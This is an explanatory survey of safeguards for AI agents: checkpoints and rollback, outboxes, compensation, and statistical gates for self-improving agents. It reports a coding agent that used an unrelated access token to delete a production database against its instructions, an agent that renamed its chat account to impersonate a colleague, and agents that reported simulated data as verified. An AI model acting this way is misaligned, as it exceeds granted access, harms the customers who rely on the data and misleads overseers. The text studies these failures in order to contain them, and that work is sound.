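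*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run networks and cloud systems, recommends that evaluations report violations in intermediate states separately from whether the system finally recovered. The STRATUS experiments measured success, time, steps and cost. They show that undo can make an agent more useful, but not how much harm users would have suffered during the attempts, or even whether severity stayed below its starting level.

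### What the severity score leaves out

The rule can protect only against damage that the severity score measures. If a plan clears an alert but corrupts a thousand customer records that no alert covers, the severity falls and STRATUS would keep the result. It would also keep a plan that causes a slow memory leak, if the leak takes two days to cause trouble. Because the rule also accepts equal severity, a plan can change ten settings, improve nothing and stay in place.

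One AIOpsLab problem shows why the choice of signals matters. A service had started with the wrong program, and 115 of 117 test requests failed even though all the components looked healthy. STRATUS detected the failure because it also checks whether user requests succeed before it declares a problem solved. A score based only on component health would have been zero.

The weights matter too. Take the application with four alerts, four violations and one unhealthy machine, and a plan that clears all four alerts but puts a second machine out of action. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, severity falls from 15 to 14 and STRATUS keeps the plan. If a lost machine has a weight of 5, severity rises from 17 to 18 and STRATUS undoes the same plan. The guarantee holds either way, though it means something different in each case. (An agent that could switch off alerts could lower its own score, a problem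 that the section on tests that the agent can influence takes up.)

The proof also depends on an assumption missing from the list of three, that the state stays the same when agents only read. But a live system changes by itself as traffic rises, disks fill up and other machines fail, so severity can climb above its starting level between plans without any agent having done anything wrong.

The rule can also attribute a change in severity to the wrong cause, which matters more for exploration. A surge of traffic during a good repair could raise severity and get the repair undone, while a drop in traffic could hide the effects of a bad one. The survey of network and cloud agents gives a made-up example of how to measure such errors. Of 40 trial changes, 20 are harmful, and the system rolls back 18 of those along with two harmless ones. It therefore catches 90% of the harmful changes and wrongly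 reverses 10% of the harmless ones. These figures can't be calculated from the overall rollback rate of 50% alone.

### How exact the undo is

Chen and colleagues try to make the exact-undo assumption true by restricting what the agent may do. Every command needs a matching undo operation. If a command has none, STRATUS rejects it or converts it into one that can be undone. For example, instead of deleting a file, it moves the file to a backup volume. It also bans some commands, such as deleting an application's entire workspace, and it doesn't let the agent chain several commands together, because nobody could check every combination.

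STRATUS can undo changes because Kubernetes keeps a description of how each component should be set up and continually adjusts the real system to match. Before each change, STRATUS saves the old description on a stack. To undo a plan, it restores the saved descriptions from last to first, and Kubernetes adjusts the components to match them.

Before many commands, STRATUS also does a dry run, in which Kubernetes processes the command and returns the result without making the change. This catches malformed commands, such as one during a repair that tried to create a type of storage with a nonexistent option. But a dry run doesn't show whether a valid change will make the application work. In the eight ITBench problems solved through restarts, 44.2% of the commands that changed the system were mistakes, such as naming a software image that the model had made up. STRATUS noticed and fixed these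 only on a later attempt, so the earlier checks had apparently missed them.

These measures bring back some of the limits of permission rules, and they require someone to know which actions can be undone. Chen and colleagues concede that their rules may miss some destructive commands, and that perfect undo is not yet possible for data inside applications or interactions with the outside world.

People can disagree about whether restarting a component is reversible. Kubernetes automatically replaces a deleted component, and STRATUS treats such deletions as reversible, but whatever the old copy held in memory is lost. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, used 30 human-labeled recovery records to rate the reversibility of common repairs from 0 to 1, and restarts scored lowest, at 0.10. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a related fault in the sandboxes (isolated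 environments) of some coding agents. A rollback restores the files but not the running programs, which keep running as if the undone edits were still in place.

In experiments by Cai and colleagues, rollbacks succeeded only 55% of the time when a language model's repairs went straight to the live system. The success rate rose to 90% when their system first simulated each repair and sent the risky ones, 35% of cases, to a person. They tested one small application with five kinds of fault, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems. Even at a 90% success rate, the chance that ten independent rollbacks all work is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%.

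The guarantee weakens gradually if the errors are small. Suppose each undo can leave severity up to $\varepsilon$ above its level at the checkpoint. The next plan then starts from the raised level and treats it as normal, so after $n$ undone plans the bound is

$$\mu(s) \le b + n\varepsilon.$$

If severity starts at 15 and each undo adds an error of 1, ten failed plans could raise it to 25. This limit doesn't hold if an undo fails completely, which could happen if a command crashed the server that receives the undo agent's instructions.

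Saving the old state is safer than working out later how to get back to it. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) tested this on changes to an agent's own instructions. Restoring a saved copy brought back the old behavior. When a model had to write an undo without seeing the old instructions, the agent still behaved measurably differently from before, although the test covered only three closely related rewrites.

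If customers make bookings while a plan runs, restoring the full checkpoint exactly would erase those bookings. The one-writer assumption doesn't prevent this, because it covers only STRATUS's agents, not customers or engineers. STRATUS avoids some of this loss by restoring only the components that its commands changed. *EvoUndo* (2026) describes the same problem in agents that modify their own software, where restoring a full snapshot to remove one bad change also removes every good change made after it.

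Agents can now reliably undo their actions inside a sandbox that nobody else uses, with little added running time. *Planarian* (2026) saves the state of an agent's sandbox after every tool call, which added 1% to the running time on a set of system administration tasks and less than 3% on a set of software-building tasks. Full snapshots added 20% and 59%, respectively. An agent in such a sandbox can come close to the ideal of being able to undo any fatal mistake, as long as everything it affects is inside the sandbox. A payment, for example, has effects outside it. In *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), agents that blindly retried after a lost confirmation duplicated such outside effects in 53% of trials.

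## Effects that a rollback cannot reach

The duplicated actions in UndoBench were external effects, which are changes to things a checkpoint does not cover. Examples include a payment, an e-mail delivered to somebody's inbox, and a deletion on another company's server. Restoring the agent's sandbox to its state of ten minutes ago does not reverse any of these.

In distributed computing this is known as the output commit problem, which *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces to work from 1985. If a program sends a message, crashes and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, it has no record of sending the message, but the recipient still has it. The classic rule is to release an output only when the system will never have to return to a state from before the release. A cash machine, for instance, should permanently record a withdrawal before it hands over the notes. The rule is hard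 for an exploring agent to follow, because the agent often can't know whether it will want to go back until it has seen what the output did.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, describe what a restored agent actually resumes from. If the checkpoint dates from time $t_0$ and the rollback happens at $t_1$, the agent typically continues from the mixture

$$(\text{restored parts at } t_0,\;\; \text{parts the checkpoint missed at } t_1,\;\; \text{outside world at } t_1).$$

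After a rollback, each part of an agent's state can be an exact copy of an earlier one, even if those parts never existed together. For example, an agent's notes may still list a key it no longer has, or a coding agent's notes may record that a file passed its tests after a rollback has brought back the broken version. Wu and colleagues ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five agent frameworks (the software that runs an agent and saves its checkpoints). Recovery failures were common, though the typical kind differed between frameworks.

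### Paying twice

In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a user asks an agent to transfer \$500 to Bob. The framework saves a checkpoint, and the agent generates a reference number and sends the money. The agent then crashes while getting a receipt, and the framework restores the checkpoint. The restored agent has no record of the payment, so it pays again.

Payment services guard against this by checking each request's reference number. If they have already seen the number, they return the earlier result and move no money. That works for an ordinary program, which repeats its request exactly after a restart. A language model writes the request again with a new reference number, so the bank finds no match and Bob ends up with \$1,000. Each transfer looks legitimate by itself, so the mistake is hard to find in an audit. Setting the model's temperature to zero doesn't reliably prevent the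 mistake, because rounding differences in the graphics processors can still change the text.

In a test with a simulated bank, the coding agent Claude Code, running the open model Qwen3-32B, paid twice in all ten trials with a checkpoint restore and in none of the ten without one. The experimenters placed the checkpoint just before the payment, so the test shows that duplicate detection fails in this situation, but not how often the situation arises. Such failures do seem to happen in practice. Zheng and colleagues found at least 45 reports of related problems across 12 frameworks, including resent e-mails and repeated charges, and none of the frameworks ensured that each outside action happened exactly once.

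Part of the fix is simple. An ordinary program can derive the reference number from something that survives the rollback, such as the invoice number, so that the bank will recognize a repeated request even if it is reworded. But somebody has to foresee the problem, and the service at the other end has to check for duplicates. Many services don't, including e-mail servers, which will deliver the same message twice.

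### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and customer records for car rental firms, kept its data with a cloud provider called Railway. It lost its database in April 2026, and two first-hand accounts describe how. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* while the data was still missing. Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* for Railway after the recovery.

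On Friday, April 24, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers try out changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. It needed an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, without realizing that it gave access to everything in the account. The agent used the token to send Railway one delete command. Within nine seconds, the command had erased the volume, including the production database that the rental firms relied on.

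The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* warns against reading much into this confession, because a language model can produce apologetic text without understanding what went wrong.

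On Saturday morning, people arrived to pick up cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails. This produced the kind of mixture Wu and colleagues describe, with the payment service still billing newer customers whose accounts no longer existed in the restored database.

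Crane believed that the command had erased the newer backups along with the volume, but according to Abdelwahab, it only made them look unavailable, and Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster. Railway's version fits better with what happened next. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, say Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of the two men getting in touch. That was on Sunday, about two days after the deletion.

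PocketOS could not have counted on this. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asked about a volume deleted on April 13. A Railway employee replied that the same command deletes a volume immediately and permanently.

### Which safeguard would have capped the loss

Rolling back the agent would have restored its conversation and perhaps its working files, but not the volume. Written instructions were in place but failed. A confirmation step would have helped only if the agent could not complete it itself, which is why Crane wants approval to be given by text message or e-mail.

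Railway offers tokens that work only in one project or one environment, but a project token might still have allowed the same deletion. A token for the staging environment could not have deleted production data. However, this token was for managing domains, and it would have needed access to production if those domains belonged to the production system. The limits that Abdelwahab describes for project tokens restrict where a token works, not which commands it can send.

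Nightly backups in a separate account would have limited the loss to one day's bookings, even if Railway had recovered nothing.

Delayed deletion would have capped the damage most tightly. When customers deleted a volume through Railway's website, they already had 48 hours to undo it, but the programming interface that the agent used had no such delay. Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes, so with the delay in place he could have recovered all the data that afternoon, regardless of the agent's reasoning or which token it had found. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

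This safeguard, too, works only under certain conditions: somebody must notice the deletion within 48 hours, and the agent must not be able to empty the trash. Delayed deletion also does not help when an agent gradually overwrites good records with bad ones. For that, the company needs separate backups from before the overwriting began.

### Holding effects back

Few providers offer a 48-hour undo, and nobody can undo an e-mail after the recipient has read it. An agent's designers can instead build in a delay on their own side. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built *Cordon*, a system that treats a whole task as one transaction. The agent's file changes go into *shadow state*, a private version of the workspace that only the agent can see and use. Messages, payments and other outgoing requests wait in an outbox. Cordon also tracks which results the agent derived from which earlier ones.

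At the end of the task, Cordon checks everything together and either applies it or throws it away. The rule for committing a transaction $T$ is

$$\text{commit}(T) \Rightarrow \text{valid}(T, C_t) \land \text{staged}(E) \land \text{recoverable}(W, D).$$

Here $C_t$ stands for the user's current intent, the agent's permissions and the system's policy. The transaction must satisfy all three, its external effects $E$ must still be in the outbox, and Cordon must still be able to reverse its file writes $W$ and deletions $D$.

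Checking the whole task catches problems that no single step reveals. For example, an agent investigating an outage might read logs that contain a secret key, summarize them and prepare a chat message for the team. Each step is reasonable, but together they could send the secret to people who shouldn't have it. In another example, a cleanup command stays inside a folder where the agent is allowed to work, but deletes far more files than the policy permits. Cordon counts the deletions in the shadow state and aborts before any real file is deleted. This avoids part of the difficulty with permission rules, which have to assess a command by its text, because Cordon can let the agent run the command and then check its effects, though only its effects on files.

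Chen, Dong and colleagues tested an agent on 45 risky tasks. Without protection, it completed the harmful action in all 45. Rules modeled on existing defenses stopped 14, detected five too late and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. But the developers built these tasks by combining nine types of existing defense with five types of risk that Cordon's rules cover. Even if the tasks had been a random sample of everything that can go wrong, 45 successes would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 6%. In a separate test, the agent resumed correctly after all 15 rollbacks. Tasks also took about a quarter less time with Cordon, but this excludes time spent waiting for approval, which could well be the largest delay.

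Cordon's protection depends on every action passing through it. If a tool can't provide a description of its effects, Cordon either refuses it or records that it crossed the boundary. By default, Cordon also blocks network access for commands, so the improvised delete command in the PocketOS case would probably not have left the machine. If Railway's address had been on Cordon's list of permitted destinations, the outcome would have depended on whether Cordon recognized the request as a deletion.

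The other premise is that the effects can wait, which seriously limits exploration. An agent can't find out whether customers respond better to shorter reminders while the reminders sit in the outbox. It also can't book a hotel for the right dates until the airline has confirmed the flight. The designers then have to split the task into several transactions, each of which releases effects that later rollbacks cannot undo. Holding effects back works well when the action comes at the end of the task, but not when the agent needs to see the results of its action.

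### A log that outlives the restore

For effects that have already left, Zheng and colleagues propose a system called ACRFence. It sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible action. After a restore, a small language model compares each new request with the log. In the payment example, this would lead to one of three responses:

- If the agent again asks to send \$500 to Bob, with a new reference number, ACRFence returns the bank's old reply. The agent carries on as if it had just paid, and no money moves.
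- If it now asks to send \$500 to Carol, ACRFence blocks the request, shows the agent the earlier payment and requires an explicit fork, meaning a new branch of the history with its own identifier.
- If it tries to use an approval that it has already spent, ACRFence tells it so before the request goes out.

Zheng and colleagues demonstrated the failures but have not built ACRFence, so there is no evidence yet on how well it works. The log has to be complete, and it has to be stored outside the checkpoint so that the restore doesn't erase it. The comparing model also has to judge correctly what counts as the same request. Suppose the restored agent notices a discount and asks to send Bob \$450. If the model treats this as a new payment and the agent forks, Bob may get \$950 in total. If the model instead mistakes a genuine second invoice for a repeat of the first, the agent has a receipt but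 Bob isn't paid for the second.

A fork makes the divergence visible but doesn't separate the effects, because all the branches act on the same outside world. If an agent tries three travel plans from the same checkpoint and each begins with a non-refundable deposit of \$100, it has spent \$300 whichever plan it keeps. In a sandbox, it could discard the other two branches without losing any money.

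Ordinary programs can do some of the checking exactly, without a model's judgment. At a checkpoint, a program can record which effects have already left the system. At a restore, it can compare that record with the log and list everything that has left since the checkpoint. At a fork, it can make sure that each branch has its own identifier and doesn't reuse another's approvals. Outside services can check too. In a very small test by Zheng and colleagues, a service that only verified that an approval was genuine accepted a spent one in both attempts, while a service that kept a list of spent approvals rejected every reuse.

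When Cordon merges the shadow state into the real workspace, it first writes a manifest of the files and effects involved. If it crashes halfway, it finishes the merge only if the files still match the manifest; otherwise it rolls them back. If the crash came while a command was running and Cordon can't prove how far the command got, it flags the merge for manual review. Exact checks like these can show that a file or an approval is unchanged, but not that two differently worded requests mean the same thing.

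*Always-On Agents*, the survey that found so few rollback mechanisms, argues that a record of an external commitment should stay traceable to the internal state that authorized it. Suppose an agent discovers that a note in its memory about a customer discount was wrong. Deleting the note keeps the error out of future e-mails, but without a record of which e-mails relied on the note, nobody can tell which of those already sent need a correction.

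### Compensation

Sending a correction is a form of compensation, a new action that offsets an effect which cannot be undone. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply an old database technique called the saga to teams of language-model agents. Each action $T_i$ has a compensating action $C_i$, which the designers define in advance. If action $T_j$ fails, the system runs

$$C_{j-1},\, C_{j-2},\, \dots,\, C_1,$$

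which offsets the completed actions in reverse order.

The paper's example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. The system books the flight to Berlin, a hotel there, the train to Cologne, a hotel in Cologne and the flight home. If the flight home turns out to be unavailable, the system can cancel the other four bookings in reverse order. It also records how the bookings depend on each other, so it can replan only the part of the trip that the failure affects. To do this, it has to save the confirmation numbers, prices and cancellation deadlines outside the agents' conversations, because a language model might lose track of them within a conversation.

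Cancelling usually costs something. If $f_i$ is the cost of compensating action $i$, a failure at step $j$ costs

$$\sum_{i=1}^{j-1} f_i.$$

Suppose the cancellation fees are \$200 for the first flight, nothing for the Berlin hotel, \$30 for the train and \$20 for the Cologne hotel. A failure at the last step then costs \$250, and three such failures cost \$750. The designers can therefore calculate a damage bound in advance, provided that every cancellation works and they limit the number of attempts. The order of the bookings also matters, because a failure to book the flight home would have cost nothing if the agent had tried it first.

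Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on planning problems in March 2025, with models that are now old. In one problem, a flight delay forces a family to rearrange airport pickups and cooking for Thanksgiving dinner. Claude 3.7 by itself made a new plan that left the turkey in the oven with nobody at home, although the instructions required somebody to watch it. To prevent such errors, SagaLLM stores the constraints separately and has other agents check the plan. These experiments are relevant to planning after a disruption, but they involved no real bookings or cancellations, so they provide no evidence that compensation works with live services.

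Compensation requires a suitable offsetting action, and it rarely restores the original situation. A refund returns the money, but the customer may already have spent a week unable to pay the rent. A second e-mail can correct a false accusation, but the recipient has still read the first. The compensating action is also an external effect. If the agent crashes after issuing a refund and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, it may issue the refund again, so compensation needs the same protection against duplicates as the original payment.

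### Mistakes that a restore would repeat

Even without external effects, restoring an agent often isn't enough. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs in which teams of agents answered questions or wrote programs, to find the first error that led to each failure. In the larger of their two collections, which supplied 88 of the runs, that error occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run. Most of the errors were wrong decisions or made-up facts about the task, and the agents carried them for a median of two-thirds of the run before the failure became visible.

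Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would probably have repeated the mistake. In the other four, the error had spread to shared information that restoring one agent's state would not correct.

Information that could have prevented the failure was usually available. In 68 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run ended, but the agents acted on it in only seven of them. In 19 others, an agent acknowledged the contradiction and continued anyway. For example, one checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

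Wang, Wen and colleagues also judged which controls could have both detected each error and reached the part of the system it affected. Several controls could qualify for the same run.

| Control | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored | 74% |
| A fixed statement of the task and its limits from the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% |
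| A rule that stops runs without progress | 40% |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |
| Review by a person | 33% |
| Checkpoint and restore | 1% |

Checkpoints probably do so badly here because they don't detect anything. They could have helped in more runs if another control had detected the problem. The percentages are estimates, since nobody reran the tasks with the controls in place. A separate copy of Claude annotated each run, and no person has systematically checked the records. In 59% of the 88 runs from the larger collection, the step Claude identified was within one step of the one human annotators had marked as decisive.

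None of the 95 runs changed anything in an outside system. In runs that do, restoring the agent would presumably be enough even less often. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe one such run from another collection, set in a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. Restoring the agent would have ended the wait, but the account would still have had the wrong name.

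## Deciding which changes to keep

Sandboxes, rollbacks and outboxes limit the harm a single attempt can do, but not the harm from changes the agent keeps afterward, such as the script that merged the records of twins.

A gate is the rule or test that determines whether a change is kept. It compares a candidate, a changed version of the agent, with the incumbent, the version in use. A candidate that passes becomes the new incumbent. A false acceptance occurs when a candidate passes even though it is unsafe or no better than the incumbent.

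### Why a higher score is not enough

The simplest gate, often called greedy, runs the candidate and the incumbent on some test tasks and keeps the candidate if it scores higher. Suppose there are 100 tasks and the two versions get different results on about 20 of them. A candidate that is only as good as the incumbent will score higher by chance about 45% of the time, and one that is really two points worse will still score higher about 29% of the time.

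Choosing among several candidates makes this worse. If eight candidates are all exactly as good as the incumbent, the incumbent has only about a one-in-nine chance of getting the highest test score.

Reusing test tasks adds another error. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, point out that an agent that sees its test results designs its next change around them. The new candidate then partly fits those tasks, so its score overstates how well it will do on others. Drawing fresh tasks for every round would remove this error, but the highest score among several candidates would still be partly due to luck, and each extra round would still add a chance of a mistake.

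*SPEAR* (Lu, Feng et al., 2026) describes a program that rewrites a language model's instructions and always returns to the wording with the best validation score. One task was to judge whether a recruiting assistant had recorded the type of employment correctly. The score measured agreement with human labels, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The chosen wording scored 0.820 on the development data but 0.377 on held-out test data. A rival method scored 0.691 on the same test data. Lu and colleagues consider the drop a sign of overfitting, though some of it may be noise because each set had only about 65 examples.

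Bad changes can add up. *PACE* (2026) reports an experiment with a small language model in which a greedy gate accepted about 15 edits per run and accuracy on unseen tasks drifted below its starting level. With a stricter statistical gate, which accepted almost no edits, accuracy stayed at its starting level.

False acceptances don't always add up, though. Sun and colleagues had a language model improve a program that predicts which trees grow on a plot of land. Over 30 runs, a greedy gate accepted about 390 changes, 75 of which brought no improvement. The final programs were still 7.04 percentage points better than the original, compared with 7.02 points for a gate with no false acceptances. Later good changes apparently made up for the bad ones.

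### From proof to statistics

The strictest test for a change is a formal proof that it is an improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this in 2003 with the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is more useful than keeping its current code and continuing to search for a better rewrite. The proof can account for uncertainty, but it requires a mathematical model of the program and its surroundings, and nobody has one for a language-model agent working on a company's servers.

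*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that if candidates may refer to the gate, no gate that always reaches a decision can both accept every improvement and reject every non-improvement. A candidate could, for example, contain a copy of the gate, use it to work out the gate's verdict, and be an improvement only if that verdict is to reject. The result still holds if the gate uses some randomness or if the designers hide it from the program that proposes changes. It no longer holds if the designers limit both the running time of each test and the number of candidates, because the gate can then check every candidate, though only against the limited test.

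Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with statistical evidence. Their gate tolerates a small probability of error, which it divides among all the attempts:

1. The agent proposes a candidate and may first try it out on development data.
2. The system freezes the candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule and the test plan.
3. Before it sees any results, the gate sets aside a part $\alpha_k$ of the error budget for attempt number $k$.
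4. Both versions run on the same freshly drawn tasks, and the gate records the difference in score on each task.
5. The candidate replaces the incumbent only if the evidence is so strong that a candidate with no real gain would produce it with probability at most $\alpha_k$. The gate has spent $\alpha_k$ whether it accepts or not.

Running both versions on the same tasks keeps an easy or difficult batch from favoring one of them. Step 3 matters because a gate that chose $\alpha_k$ afterward could always choose a value that the candidate passes. The system also has to store the attempt number where a restart can't reset it.

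The gate can measure the evidence by tracking the money of an imaginary gambler, who starts with one unit and bets a fifth of their current money on the candidate at each task. A win multiplies the money by 1.2, a loss multiplies it by 0.8, and a tie leaves it unchanged. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the money can't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha_k$ is at most $\alpha_k$. For $\alpha_k = 0.025$, the money has to reach 40 units, which would take 21 wins in a row, or more wins if there are some losses. The gate can check the total after every task and stop as soon as it reaches $1/\alpha_k$.

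### Why the budget holds

The error budget $\delta$ is the total probability of false acceptance allowed over the whole series. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances (the union bound), so

$$\Pr(\text{any false acceptance}) \le \sum_k \Pr(\text{false acceptance at attempt } k) \le \sum_k \alpha_k \le \delta.$$

The attempts don't have to be independent, so later candidates may build on earlier ones. The budget can also cover an unlimited number of attempts. With $\alpha_k = \delta/[k(k+1)]$, the parts add up to exactly $\delta$, because $1/[k(k+1)] = 1/k - 1/(k+1)$ and all the terms except the first cancel. Without a shared budget, testing 100 useless candidates at a 5% level each would give about a 99% chance of accepting at least one, if the tests were independent.

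With $\delta = 0.05$, there is therefore at least a 95% chance that every accepted change raises the true average score. Wu, Yin and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The gate may never accept anything, because the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will find improvements. A higher average can also hide a rare disaster, such as an occasional deleted backup. The guarantee covers only one scoring rule and one source of tasks, so it may no longer hold if the environment changes (see the next section). It also assumes that the agent can't alter the gate, the test data or the record of the budget.

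If the gate tested one trained model, the result applies only to that model. The same training procedure could produce a worse model next time, so adopting the procedure would require tests over several training runs.

### What the evidence costs

Wu, Yin and colleagues give a formula for how many paired tests are enough. If scores run from 0 to 1, the true gain is $\mu$, and the gate should miss a real improvement with probability at most $\beta$, a simple test needs about

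$$n = \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_k)} + \sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2$$

tasks. For a budget of 0.05 split as above, a true gain of 0.05 and a 90% chance of accepting it ($\beta = 0.1$), the first attempt has $\alpha_1 = 0.025$, so

$$n = \frac{2}{0.0025}\,(1.921 + 1.517)^2 \approx 9{,}500.$$

| Attempt | Permitted chance of false acceptance | Paired tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 9,500 |
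| 10 | 0.045% | 14,700 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 20,100 |
| 1,000 | 0.000005% | 25,200 |

The permitted error falls by a factor of about 5,000 between attempts 1 and 100, but the number of tests per attempt only doubles, because it depends on the logarithm of the error. The first 100 attempts would still take about 1.8 million paired tests. The size of the gain affects the number of tests much more, and for a gain of 0.01, the first attempt alone would need about 236,000.

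Other tests can need far fewer pairs, because the formula has to cover the worst case, in which the two versions get very different results on most tasks. If every task is scored pass or fail and the versions differ on only one task in ten, a test that counts wins and losses needs roughly 400 pairs at attempt 1 and 1,300 at attempt 100 for the same gain of 0.05.

A gate can also save tests by reusing them, if it reveals very little about the results. Sun and colleagues' gate, REUSE, has one fixed set of test tasks and tells the agent only which candidate, if any, it accepted. The agent's later proposals can then depend on the test tasks only through this list of decisions, and the gate can reserve part of the error budget for every list that could occur. If the agent proposes $K$ candidates per round, the number of possible lists with $p$ acceptances before round $t$ is

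$$\binom{t-1}{p} K^p.$$

With eight candidates per round and three earlier acceptances, this limits each comparison in round 50 to an error probability of about one in 80 trillion. But because of the logarithm, the smallest gain the gate can reliably detect is only about twice as large as in round 1.

In the tree experiment with 2,000 test examples, REUSE made no false acceptances and gained 7.02 points. A gate that split the budget equally over all 1,600 possible comparisons also made no false acceptances, but gained only 2.35 points. REUSE probably did better because it uses more of its budget early, when large improvements are still available. Since the equal split made no false acceptances either, the experiment doesn't show that the correction for reuse was necessary.

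### How the budget performed in simulations

Wu, Yin and colleagues first tested the Statistical Gödel Machine's gate on a program that calculates areas under curves. The program had only seven precision settings and 36 tasks, so they could compute the true score of every setting and count false acceptances exactly. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. A simpler gate, which accepted any candidate that did better on eight sampled tasks, made at least one false acceptance in 76.5% of the runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine's gate made none and reached a final success rate of 77.66%, compared with 75.82% for the simpler gate, but it used 8.9 times as many tests.

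However, testing each candidate at a 5% level without a shared budget also produced no false acceptances, and it reached 77.68% with slightly fewer tests than the budgeted gate. The benefit therefore came from careful testing, and the shared budget added nothing measurable. When passing a task required higher accuracy, even the quick gate made no errors, and all three gates ended with the same score.

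In a second set of simulations, with made-up gains and losses, the budget reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3.35–3.95% to 0.15–0.20%. Nearly all the errors it prevented were acceptances of changes that had no effect. Without the budget, at most one run in 2,000 accepted a harmful change.

The budgeted gate accepted fewer useful changes than the other gate. When the largest available gain was 0.25, it accepted 5.0 per run and the other gate accepted 5.4. When the largest gain was 0.10, it accepted 0.32 and the other gate accepted 1.30, so the budget reduced the number of useful changes by three quarters to prevent errors that were almost all harmless. This loss was partly due to the particular test, which was weak at detecting small gains. But at the tenth attempt, no test limited to 512 observations could have detected a gain of 0.10 more than 14.6% of the time.

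Wu, Yin and colleagues also used the gate to train a real image classifier. The first candidate was 11.9 points better on 25,000 freshly drawn tests, and the gate accepted it. The second had looked 0.43 points better during development. In the new tests, it corrected 401 of the incumbent's errors but made 405 new ones, so the gate rejected it. A greedy gate using the development data would have accepted it. This was a single run with two attempts, so it shows the procedure works in practice but gives little evidence about its long-run error rate.

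### Limiting the share of bad changes

A gate may have only a few hundred test tasks. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, propose a gate called TRUST that aims for less and therefore accepts more. It allows some bad changes and limits their share among the accepted ones. A change counts as bad if it lowers the true score by at least a tolerance $\varepsilon$. If $F$ is the number of bad changes accepted and $R$ the number of all changes accepted, TRUST guarantees that

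$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{F}{\max(R, 1)}\right] \le q.$$

The gate becomes more lenient with each acceptance. With 30 rounds and a limit $q$ of 30% divided equally, each round may use up 1 percentage point. At first, TRUST tests candidates at a 1% level. After four acceptances it can use a 5% level, because a bad fifth change would make up at most a fifth of the accepted changes, so the test still adds at most 1 percentage point to the expected share of bad changes. In the full system, a language model moves some of the budget toward promising candidates, but the total stays the same, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

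TRUST also reuses its test tasks. To compensate, it requires stronger evidence when a task has appeared before, and the guarantee holds only if this correction is large enough. Gao and colleagues don't explain how to determine the right size.

The researchers tested the gate with agents that rewrote their own prompts, memory and ways of working. They used two language models and three benchmarks, two on answering questions about texts and one on programming. In each of the six combinations of model and benchmark, the agents had 200 validation tasks and 30 rounds, and the researchers repeated every run five times. The averages were as follows.

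| Gate | Accepted changes that brought no improvement | Final gain | Largest drop along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.59% | 23.6 points | 5.0 points |
| PACE (no shared budget) | 1.11% | 22.4 points | 0.01 points |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | 0% | 2.8 points | 0 points |
| TRUST | 2.78% | 24.8 points | 0.05 points |

The Statistical Gödel Machine accepted only three changes in all 30 runs, and a second version accepted none. The sample-size calculation helps explain why. With 200 paired tests and the 5% budget above, the simple test requires an observed gain of 19 points on the first attempt and 31 on the thirtieth.

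TRUST did far better in these experiments than its guarantee requires. Gao and colleagues set $q$ to 30% and $\varepsilon$ to 10 points, so the guarantee would have held even if almost a third of the accepted changes had lowered the score by 10 points or more. The 2.78% figure is stricter because it counts every accepted change that brought no improvement. PACE had an even lower share of such changes, although it has no guarantee for the whole series.

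The greedy gate ended only 1.2 points behind TRUST and was ahead in two of the six settings. It accepted about half of the good changes, while TRUST accepted between 11% and 21% of them. The greedy gate may be good enough for an agent that can practice in a sandbox, if somebody checks the final version. It is less suitable for an agent that works while it improves, because users would experience the drops along the way.

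### When one bad change is too many

Suppose an agent accepts 1,000 changes. If the probability of any false acceptance is limited to 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that all 1,000 are real improvements. Limiting the expected share of false acceptances to 5% instead allows about 50 changes that are not real improvements.

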